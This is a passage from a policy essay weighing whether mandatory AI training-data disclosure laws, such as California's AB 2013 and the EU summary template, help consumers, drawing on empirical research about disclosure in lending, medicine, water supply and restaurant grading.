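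They do suggest some other approaches. People facing a hard choice usually want advice more than data, and can often get it from friends, customer ratings or expert reviewers. The law can set a sensible default, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. It can require companies to offer a basic, uniform version of a product, which makes prices easier to compare. It can also ban practices that are too likely to end in disaster.

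They add that expert intermediaries do not need disclosure laws to do their work. That may be true of a restaurant critic, who can eat the food, but it is much less convincing for training data. An outside tester can measure how a chatbot behaves, but cannot tell from using it whether the developer trained it on customers' private messages. The reviewer in The Regulatory Review raises a similar problem with medicines, where companies have sometimes hidden the results of unfavourable trials.

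### The same doubts about technology companies

Critics of technology companies have reached similar conclusions by thinking about power instead of attention. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that looking inside a system does not give people any control over it. If the people responsible have nothing to fear from exposure, they can carry on as before. Neel Guha and colleagues made the related point in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that a disclosure rule can be feasible without protecting anyone.

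Monika Zalnieriute (2021) used the term "transparency-washing" for companies promoting their openness to distract from larger issues, such as how much power they hold. Her examples were voluntary transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. Under a legal duty, a company no longer chooses whether to publish, but it may still advertise its compliance as proof of responsibility, which is easier when the duty is vague.

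Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, applies the argument directly to the EU summary. Like Shen and colleagues, Buick thinks transparency is only as useful to copyright owners as the rights they already have. In the EU those rights depend on opting out of text and data mining, and Buick thinks the AI Act does not fix the flaws in that arrangement.

A photographer who never opted out might learn from a summary that a developer copied their website, but would have no claim if the exception covers the copying. Opting out afterwards would not change a model already trained. Buick expects individual creators to gain little while developers bear the cost of compliance.

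Buick still regards transparency as necessary and finds the developers' arguments for secrecy largely unconvincing. In Buick's view, legislators have to decide how to divide the benefits of AI between developers and the people whose work they use, and a summary can only inform that decision.

### Craswell's reply

Craswell agrees with "roughly 85%" of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case, but objects to how they measure failure. They cite studies in which most readers misunderstood a disclosure, such as one where 90% did not understand how a loan's annual percentage rate relates to its simple interest rate. The disclosure may still have helped the other 10%. Whether that is enough to justify the disclosure depends on its cost and how much was at stake. Craswell found no study in their article that compared total costs with total benefits and showed a net loss.

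The larger objection is that disclosure can improve products even if most readers remain confused. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* be customers' estimate of it. A disclosure that helps people choose among existing products, which Craswell calls static, has to bring *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure gives companies a reason to make better products, and customers only have to notice changes in safety for it to work. That incentive depends on ∂*r*/∂*s*, the rate at which *r* changes with *s*, which ideally equals 1.

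For example, suppose a developer could spend $6 per customer to spare each customer $10 of expected harm. If customers notice only half of the improvement, they will pay $5 more for the product, and the developer loses $1 on each. If a disclosure raises the share they notice to 70%, they will pay $7 more and the improvement becomes profitable. In both cases, customers could be wrong about how safe the product is overall.

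In a survey about American nutrition labels, only 22% of patients could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread. Yet in Craswell's best example, high-fat salad dressings began losing market share much faster in 1994, when the labels became compulsory.

This is a good answer to the claim that disclosure must fail if most readers cannot understand it. But it helps AB 2013 less than it might seem, because Craswell adds that companies compete over a disclosure only when it differs between them. Cigarette makers advertised their tar levels but never the standard health warning. If every large developer answers "yes" when California asks about personal information, they will likewise not compete over that answer. A developer that removed 90% of the personal information from its data would still have to answer "yes", so for that question ∂*r*/∂*s* is zero. It could describe the removal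 under the heading for data cleaning, but a reader would struggle to distinguish that description from one by a developer that had removed much less.

Craswell also asks what the alternative is, since many of the obstacles that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, such as hasty lawmaking and badly chosen standards, would also undermine rules on conduct. A regulator that banned training on private messages would still need to know what developers had trained on, so enforcing the ban would involve some disclosure, at least to the regulator.

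### Bubb's reply

Bubb accepts that many disclosures fail and expects a fair review to lead to the repeal of a substantial number. But Bubb disagrees with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's proposal to presume against disclosure in every case, and would instead have regulators compare the costs and benefits of each disclosure with those of the alternatives.

A study of Los Angeles linked restaurant hygiene grades to a 20% fall in food-borne illness, while a study of San Diego and New York found no benefit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that accurate grading is hard to achieve. Bubb would instead ask what Los Angeles did better, since grading in the other cities had obvious faults. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score in the next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's answer to this kind of reply is that reformers have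 tried to fix disclosure for decades, and it would be working by now if it could work. That is a fair reason to demand evidence before passing another mandate, but it does not justify ignoring a version that seems to have worked.

Bubb also points out that the book deals only with disclosures meant to inform careful thought, while others work by prompting a quick reaction. After Starbucks displayed calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve. This reply does little to support training data laws, because people do not have a long document on a developer's website in front of them when they choose.

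### Forms for consumers and summaries for experts

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is about inexpert people facing unfamiliar decisions, so only some of it applies to a publisher's lawyer or a privacy regulator reading an EU summary.

| Objection | Form handed to a consumer | Summary posted for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Too long to use | Applies | Mostly does not apply: experts often need more detail |
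| Too many disclosures at once | Applies | Applies weakly: reading them is part of the job, but staff time is limited |
| Readers do not want to decide | Applies | Does not apply |
| Companies control the wording | Applies | Applies, though a fixed template limits it |
| Readers lack the power to act | Applies | Depends on their legal rights and resources |
| Lawmakers treat the problem as solved | Applies | Applies equally |

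The length that makes a disclosure hard for consumers to use mostly helps experts. A consumer could do little with a list of 100,000 web domains, but a publisher can search it for its own sites in seconds and would prefer a complete list. Cutting the list to make it readable would remove most of its value. A posted summary also adds almost nothing to the forms consumers have to deal with, because it takes no attention from people who never open it.

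Ben-Shahar and Schneider see disclosure as unfair because it gives the most help to people who need it least, and having experts read the disclosures does not remove that unfairness. A large publisher can pay someone to study the summaries and can sue over what they find, while a self-published novelist probably cannot. A regulator or campaign group could act for the novelist, but only if it has the staff and chooses to take the case.

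The critique therefore applies more strongly to California's law, which relies on consumers, than to the EU's. The EU summary is more vulnerable to Buick's objection that the rights it helps people enforce may be too weak.

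## Whether readers understand disclosures or take false comfort from them

AB 2013 relies on consumers, so its prospects depend heavily on how they treat disclosures. Researchers have studied how software shoppers, borrowers and patients treat the disclosures they already receive. The results bear on two of the critics' charges: that people learn little from disclosures, and that disclosures reassure them anyway.

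### How many people open a disclosure

Economists' standard answer to the worry that buyers do not read contracts is that an informed minority can protect everyone else, as Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979. If enough buyers read the terms and reject bad ones, a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer decent terms to all. In their numerical example, a third of buyers were informed. The same reasoning could support AB 2013, because a few careful readers might discipline developers on behalf of the millions who do not read disclosures carefully.

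*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured the size of this minority using a month of browsing records from 45,091 households, which showed every page each user opened and for how long. Among people shopping on the websites of 66 software companies, only 0.1% to 0.2% opened the licence agreement for at least one second, and on average they left too quickly to have read more than a small part of it. The final version (2014) covered 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and reached the same conclusion.

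The researchers also checked whether so few readers could still influence a seller. They estimated the cost of offering maintenance and support, a term that buyers would like, and assumed that every informed shopper would refuse to buy without it. The seller would still do better to lose all of those shoppers than to offer the term. The researchers estimated that this would probably remain true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers.

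Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason for suspicion. Bakos and colleagues suggest that people may sensibly rely on an established firm's reputation. If so, users of the best-known chatbots are the least likely to look for a training data summary.

Making a disclosure easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used browsing data to compare more and less prominent licence agreements and found that prominence had little effect on how many people read them. The few who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided its terms were. This is a serious problem for a law that expects readers to change their choices. However, licences mostly cover disputes that buyers never expect to have, and some people may care more about where a chatbot's data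 came from.

The earlier calculation assumed that 2% of a chatbot's million users found its summary, which looks high given these figures. At the rate for software licences, between 1,000 and 2,000 people would open it. Under the same assumptions about understanding and ability to act, 60 to 120 of them could act on what they read, compared with 1,200 in the original example.

One reason people do not read is the time it takes. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, took the policies of the 75 most popular websites, which had a median length of 2,514 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take:

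10 minutes × 1,462 sites = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

Skimming was not much better. In an online test, people took about 6.3 minutes to find the answer to one basic question, which comes to 154 hours a year. The researchers valued the reading time at $781 billion nationwide, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

No sensible person would read 1,462 policies, and McDonald and Cranor accept that many sites pose no threat that a given visitor cares about. Their figure shows the burden of taking the policy of notice and choice literally. The burden for training data is far smaller, since someone who used five AI products and spent ten minutes on each summary would need less than an hour a year. The larger obstacle is that most people would gain little from reading even one summary, because they would probably keep using the same chatbot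 whatever it said.

### How much readers understand

People who do read a disclosure often misunderstand it, even when a lot of money is at stake. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested this for the US Federal Trade Commission with 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places. Participants answered questions about two imaginary loans using cost forms for each. Half used the forms then in circulation, and half used a new three-page form that the researchers had designed.

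Participants with the existing forms got 61% of the answers right on average, compared with 80% for those with the new form. The table gives the share who got particular points wrong.

| What the borrower had to work out | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Whether the loan included charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
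| Whether refinancing within two years would bring a penalty | 68% | 44% |
| Size of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of the two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Whether a large "balloon" payment fell due, and how much | 30% | 30% |

The new form worked because its designers started with what a borrower most needed to know, left out less important or confusing items, and put every key cost on the first page. It helped most with complicated loans. It also helped borrowers with good and poor credit about equally, so inexperienced customers were not the only ones who had trouble with the old forms.

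This is good evidence that design matters, but nearly a quarter of people with the better form still could not pick the cheaper loan. Participants also had the form in front of them and a researcher asking about it, while real borrowers would find it in the stack of forms that Ben-Shahar described.

Medical research offers favorable conditions for disclosure. People who join a clinical trial must give informed consent, so staff usually explain the study, hand over a written form and ask for a signature, and the decision concerns the participants' own health. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what participants understood. About 76% knew that they could leave at any time, and 67% understood the potential risks and side effects. Only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood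 that chance would decide which treatment they received.

Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years, despite the attention ethics committees had given to consent. A more recent review, *The reality of informed consent*, reported generally lower levels and concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood everything they had agreed to.

Consent can still be made clearer. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) pooled randomised trials of ways to improve participants' understanding. Better-written forms and longer conversations raised understanding significantly, while videos and other multimedia did not. The result for forms is less solid than the pooled average suggests, because only 41% of the individual attempts to improve a form produced a significant gain.

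*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke study. The forms were the 21-page original that a drug company had used, a 14-page version that the researchers rewrote in plainer language, and a three-page version they based on an official American template. Readers of the 14-page form answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for the original and 69% for the three-page form. The difference between the three-page form and the original was not statistically significant.

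The three-page form's poor results are a reason for concern about California's law, which requires a "high-level summary". Shortening a document can remove the explanation readers need to understand the rest. A sentence stating that a dataset "includes personal information" is short and easy to read, but it leaves users to guess whether the model might repeat their address.

### What the successful disclosures had in common

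Payday lending provides the clearest case of a simple disclosure changing what people do. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. American law already required lenders to state the cost as an annual percentage rate, usually well over 400%. But when a survey firm telephoned 185 borrowers for Bertrand and Morse's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (2009), about half said they did not know the rate. Many of the others said it was around 15%, apparently confusing the annual rate with the fee.

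Bertrand and Morse persuaded a large lender to change the envelopes in which it handed over the cash at 77 stores. On randomly chosen days, the envelope carried one of three messages, and on other days borrowers got the usual plain one:

- **Annual rates.** The message compared the rate on a payday loan (443%) with rates on a credit card, a car loan and a subprime mortgage.
- **Dollar costs.** It showed that borrowing $300 for three months would cost $270 in payday fees, compared with $15 on a credit card.
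- **Repayment times.** It showed how often borrowers typically renewed a loan before paying it off.

Over the next four months, borrowers who received the plain envelope took out a loan in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar message lowered that by 5.9 percentage points, a fall of about 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. The other two messages had smaller and less certain effects. A savings planner the researchers included in some envelopes made no difference.

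An 11% fall from a single exposure to a printed envelope is impressive, although most of the borrowing continued. Only about a fifth of the borrowers agreed to take part, and the researchers could not see loans from other companies. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the consumer credit blog Credit Slips, adds that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed. If a law required the message everywhere, lenders would have a strong incentive to look for ways to weaken its effect.

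Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, who support transparency, concluded in their review *Disclosure* (2014) that disclosures work better when they are simple, standardised, vivid and easy to compare. The payday envelope and the new mortgage form fit this description well. Their designers chose a few facts directly relevant to a decision and expressed them in units people already cared about. Borrowers also received the envelope without having to look for it.

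It would be hard to do the same for training data. Everyone would rather pay $15 than $270, but California asks developers how many data points their datasets contain, and a user can't tell whether a larger number is better. A larger dataset might make a model more capable, but it might also be more likely to include the user's own writing. Even a well-designed label would need an agreed measure of what makes training data good or bad for the person reading the label.

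### Comfort without understanding

Emanuel and colleagues also asked participants how well informed they felt. Between 93% and 96% said "well informed" or "very well informed", with no significant difference between the three forms. Yet people who read the original form got about a third of the test questions wrong. Some had probably forgotten details, since they could not look back at the form, but many who felt well informed had missed important facts about the study.

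Some people take comfort from disclosures they have never read. Joseph Turow, a communication researcher, reported in *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003) that 57% of American adults who used the internet at home believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their personal information with other companies. A privacy policy only describes what a company does with personal information, which may include selling it. Turow, Hennessy and Draper found in *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018) that the mistake was still widespread in surveys up to 2015.

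These surveys are probably the best evidence for the charge of false comfort, because the mere existence of a document misled people. However, they recorded what people believed without testing whether the belief made them less careful. The name also contributed to the confusion, since "privacy policy" sounds like a promise of privacy. "Training data summary" doesn't sound like a promise, so a similar survey about AI might well find less confusion.

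Privacy seals are badges that websites display to show that an outside body has approved their practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman checked sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, against independent safety tests and found that they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. An earlier study, which McDonald and Cranor cite, found that sites with TRUSTe seals typically had less protective privacy policies.

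Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A site that people already trust gains little from a badge, while a dubious one gains a lot, so lax standards attract dubious sites. This does not carry over directly to mandatory disclosure, because when the law makes every developer publish a summary, having one cannot identify the worst developers. The problem could return if some developers advertised their compliance as a sign of quality, or if users mistook the European Commission's template for the Commission's approval.

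Unread documents can also do harm after something has gone wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how ordinary people respond when they discover that a seller deceived them. It concludes that fine print people had not read when they signed still had a "significant and detrimental effect" on them after they discovered the deception. A posted summary is not a contract, but users who learned that a company had trained a model on their messages might be slower to complain if the company could point to a page that had disclosed it.

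### When disclosure makes the discloser behave worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. The best-known experiment on this, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, concerned conflicts of interest in which an adviser stands to gain from giving bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how the experiment worked.

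Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess. Others, the advisers, had better information about the jar and sent the estimators a suggested figure. The experimenters set up three versions:

1. The adviser earned whatever the estimator earned, so both wanted an accurate guess.
2. The adviser earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator did not know this.
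3. The adviser again earned more from a high guess, but the estimator received a written disclosure saying so.

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They therefore earned less with disclosure than without it, while the advisers earned more. The researchers later got very similar results when they replaced the coins with house prices.

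Advisers may exaggerate after a disclosure for two reasons. They may do so strategically, because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that having been honest by disclosing, they are freer to act in their own interest, an effect called moral licensing. A follow-up study strongly supported moral licensing, as participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. The evidence on strategic exaggeration was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned their advice down after disclosure, fearing that an obvious exaggeration would put the listener off.

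Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the basic result with a different task, in which 97 advisers helped 97 strangers estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The advisers' suggestions were 29 dots too high on average when they kept their conflict of interest hidden, and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. The strangers trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, but their own estimates still rose from 14 dots too high to 100.

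The disclosure made people more suspicious, so false comfort does not explain these results. People did not know how much to adjust. A reader of a training data summary could easily have the same problem. They might learn that a chatbot's medical answers draw partly on advertisements but have no idea how much to discount any given answer.

In another experiment, distrust did not protect people from bad advice. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and had half of them advise the other half on which of two prize draws to enter. One draw was plainly better, but some advisers would win a prize only if their partner chose the worse one. The share of partners who chose the worse draw was 42% when these advisers did not disclose this incentive and 76% when they did.

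People who were told of the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. The disclosure came across as a request for a favour, which was awkward to refuse while the adviser was watching. The pressure eased when people could choose in private or change their minds later, or when they learned of the conflict from someone else.

Those remedies suggest that the effect has little to do with training data summaries, since a person reading a web page has no adviser to feel embarrassed about disappointing. Moral licensing is a more plausible concern. A developer's managers might feel less uneasy about using people's private messages once the company had disclosed the practice. But the people who select the data may not be the ones who write the summary, and the advisers in these experiments acted alone, so the research does not establish that a large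 company behaves the same way.

### When disclosure lowers trust or improves advice

Disclosure sometimes makes people more wary, as its supporters want. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe a study in which participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who also heard that the doctor would profit from it trusted the doctor less and were less likely to say they would come back. Other research they cite points the opposite way. In one survey, more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Disclosure can also raise trust if people take it as a sign of honesty or professional standing.

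The strongest contrary evidence comes from the second dot experiment in *Nothing to Declare*, which let advisers choose between a payment scheme that rewarded accurate advice and one that rewarded exaggeration. When advisers could keep their choice secret, 63% took the scheme that gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
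|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average error in the advice | 62 dots too high | 8 dots too high |
| Partners who guessed within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |
| Partners' average earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 |

Listeners did not need to be good at interpreting disclosures, because most advisers had avoided the conflict of interest they would have had to disclose. A third experiment, with 248 advisers, found the same pattern. About 39% accepted the conflict when they could hide it, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory. When disclosure was voluntary, 23% accepted it, but the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser declined to disclose.

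Sah and Loewenstein conclude that disclosure tends to backfire when a conflict of interest is unavoidable and to help when people can avoid it. A developer planning a new model can still leave out a dubious source to avoid reporting it, but one that has already released a model would have to train it again. Both laws nonetheless cover models released before they took effect. Companies may not respond to disclosure as these volunteers did, since a volunteer was giving up a few dollars and a developer might be giving up a better model.

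Readers can also do better when they can compare advice. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value, whether or not the adviser's conflict of interest was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict, but only if both pieces of advice arrived together, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

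### Experiments on training data and trust in AI

A few researchers have tested how people react to information about training data. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar showed 430 people a prototype AI classification system and information about its training data. They varied how well people had labelled the data (tagged each example with the right answer so that a model can learn from it), whether participants saw the system perform, and whether its performance showed racial bias.

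Good labelling made the training data seem more credible, which led participants to trust the system more. That extra trust disappeared when they saw the system produce biased results. This is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, because people stopped relying on a favourable account of the data once they had evidence of how the system behaved. But such an account can still raise trust until a fault becomes visible. Racial bias was easy to see in this experiment, whereas a chatbot's user may never learn that an answer was wrong.

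In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and two colleagues tested whether people could spot racial bias by looking at training data. Participants saw examples from the data for a system that recognises facial expressions. In one version, nearly all the happy faces were white and nearly all the sad faces were Black, so a model might learn to associate race with mood. Across three experiments, most participants noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, mainly when the data showed Black people as unhappy.

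These participants saw actual examples from the data, arranged so that the imbalance was visible. Both laws require far less than that. If most participants missed the imbalance, consumers are unlikely to infer the same problem from a written summary. The result also supports having a varied group of readers, because people a bias would harm may recognise it sooner.

Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt got more hopeful results in *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021). They gave users short explanations of the data behind several AI systems and found that these could influence how trustworthy people judged a system to be and help them assess its fairness. The explanations were designed for lay readers, like the payday envelope and unlike a legal notice. All three studies showed participants the information directly, so they measure how people react after the hardest step for a posted summary, which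 is getting people to see it.

### Summaries that few consumers will open

If only one or two users in a thousand open a summary, most of the reactions in these experiments will be rare in practice. Few people will misread the document or trust a chatbot more because its data sounds impressive. With so few readers, the contents of AB 2013 summaries are unlikely to inform or mislead consumers on a large scale.

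A summary's existence could reassure more people than its contents help, because being reassured requires no reading. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's million users hear that its maker has published the information the law requires, and that 57% of those wrongly take this as reassurance, the share in Turow's first survey of privacy policies. That would be 28,500 people, compared with the 60 to 120 who could act on what they read. Both percentages are guesses when applied to AI, and some of the reassured would have trusted the chatbot anyway. But if even one in a hundred of the 28,500 became less careful as a result, that would be 285 people, which is still more than the number who could act on what they read.

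Many users may not know these summaries exist, which would limit both the false comfort and the benefit. The people who do know are more likely to be legislators, journalists and those who buy software for large organisations. None of the experiments tested whether such people become less careful once a disclosure law is in force, and their mistakes would matter more than a single consumer's. For example, a hospital's purchasing officer who checks only that a supplier has posted its summary may approve a flawed system for thousands of patients.

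## Whether having to publish changes what companies do

A disclosure that hardly anyone reads can still change the company that has to publish it. Loewenstein and colleagues found that in several industries, consumers barely reacted to a new label but producers changed their products anyway. If AI developers respond the same way, a training data law could reduce harm even though very few consumers will open the summaries.

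Most of the studies in one review found that calorie counts on American menus had little or no effect on what customers ordered. But a comparison of old menus from nine fast-food chains found that restaurants in places with calorie labelling had added healthier main dishes. The average calories in a main dish did not improve relative to restaurants in places without labelling, probably because the richest dishes became richer. Energy labels on household appliances also had more effect on manufacturers than on shoppers. In the EU, so many products of some types reached the top A rating that regulators created A+ and A++.

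Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. They suspect that sellers overestimate how many people are looking, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. They also wonder whether the effect will last once sellers notice that few customers care. An AI developer would notice quickly because it can count visits to its summary page.

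Other pressures, such as energy prices, could explain some of these changes. Better evidence comes from studies that compare companies that must disclose with similar companies that don't have to.

### Mine safety records

American mine operators have long had to report injuries to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes safety records online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly publicly traded companies, to repeat this information in their financial reports. It also required them to file a notice with the SEC whenever inspectors issued an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

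*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Because the facts were already public, the comparison could isolate the effect of publishing them somewhere more prominent. According to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, inspectors' citations for safety breaches fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%. The drop in productivity suggests that the companies made real changes.

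Much of the pressure probably came from investors. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Share prices also reacted more sharply, by a median of 1.4 percentage points, to breaches that companies reported in both places. Investors already read financial filings, but they may not have known about the agency's website or may have struggled to interpret its data.

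The main weakness is that companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine belonging to a listed company. The disaster could have made other listed owners more careful regardless of what they had to publish. A second weakness is that mine operators report their own injuries, and they had more reason to under-report once investors were watching. However, citations, which are written by inspectors, fell by a similar amount.

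For AI, the study supports putting information where people with influence already look. A developer's investors might well care about a dataset that exposes the company to copyright claims, but both training data laws let developers publish the information only on their own websites.

### Drinking water reports

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to report to their customers each year on water quality, including any breach of federal standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers had to provide the report only on request. Larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to customers. The first reports covered 1998.

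Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports reduced larger suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

The same two researchers and a colleague then tested whether this held nationally, in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022). They used records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. They matched suppliers just above or well above the threshold for a stricter duty with similar suppliers below it, then compared how violations changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences.

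Among suppliers that had to publish, the average number of health violations fell by 0.023 a year. Among the matched smaller suppliers, it rose by 0.016. The raw estimate of the effect is therefore:

−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039 violations per supplier per year

Suppliers in the publishing group had averaged 0.127 violations a year before the change, so this is a reduction of about 31%. A fuller model that accounts for differences in size and trends in each state gives about 33%. The reduction lasted for at least the four years studied. Requiring suppliers to mail the report or put it online had no reliable additional effect.

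Ordinary customer pressure is unlikely to explain this. Nearly every supplier is a local monopoly, and Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of the water a household buys, so suppliers would lose very little revenue if customers drank bottled water instead. The effect was also no stronger in richer areas or areas that voted Democratic, which makes political pressure a less likely explanation. The researchers think preparing the reports probably led managers to run their systems better, although the study had no data on those changes.

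The water study offers the best support for the idea that training data summaries could change what developers do even if nobody reads them. Some AI developers kept no record of their training data, and having to describe it might force them to start. But the water suppliers already knew about their violations, which they had been reporting to regulators for years, and they had legal limits to meet. A developer that starts recording its sources will understand its data better, but the record won't give it a standard to meet.

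Some of the apparent improvement in water quality may also come from violations that went unrecorded or unreported. A federal audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Random omissions would only make an effect harder to detect, but the effect would look larger than it was if omissions became more common among larger suppliers. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found that suppliers chose when or how to sample in ways that avoided recording a violation. Checking for this nationally would have required paper files from thousands of suppliers.

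Baker and colleagues could test for one kind of manipulation. Adding more disinfectant kills microbes but can create by-products that may cause cancer, so suppliers might have reduced one type of violation by increasing the other. The researchers found no sign of this, although by-product violations were rare during the period.

### Clinical trials

Researchers testing a drug usually measure many outcomes, and some will improve by chance. If they can choose the main outcome afterwards, an ineffective drug may appear to work. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers state their main outcome in advance.

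*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test treatments for heart disease.

| | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published from 2000, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
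| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

This fits the theory that registration stopped researchers from choosing their best result, but Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish the cause. Every later trial was registered in advance and none of the earlier ones was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. The funding institute had become more involved in designing trials, and ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

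Registration also makes researchers commit to a plan before they know the result, whereas the training data laws require disclosure only after training. Developers who expect to disclose may choose their data differently, but they don't have to commit to a plan that outsiders can later compare with what they did.

A later duty to post trial results on the same register has worked much less well. US law requires many trials to report within a year of finishing and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. Regulators had not fined anyone. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

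Anyone could spot missing results by comparing the due date with the register, but many sponsors still failed to publish. The study had no comparison group in which regulators used fines, so it could not measure how much fines would have helped. It does show that a large penalty in a statute is not enough to secure compliance.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

The Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades that impressed Bubb, and that Fung, Graham and Weil used as their model of targeted transparency, now look much less successful than they once did. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the county introduced grades in 1998. They also reported that diners began to favour cleaner restaurants and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

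Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the fall in illness and found that the evidence did not support it. They had set out to build on Jin and Leslie's result with a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, using hospital admissions to measure success. But admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect, so they returned to the Los Angeles case and extended the hospital data from five years to 26.

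The longer record shows a major salmonella outbreak in southern California that peaked around 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from that peak when grading began. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so it covered only the decline. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

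They also found a fault in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to remove general changes in hospital use. The full calculation would be:

effect of grades = (food-borne change in Los Angeles − food-borne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)

Their model instead assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they were moving in opposite directions. In one version of the analysis, which added another common cause of food poisoning, correcting this cut the estimated fall in illness from about 26% to about 10%. A 10% fall could easily have arisen by chance.

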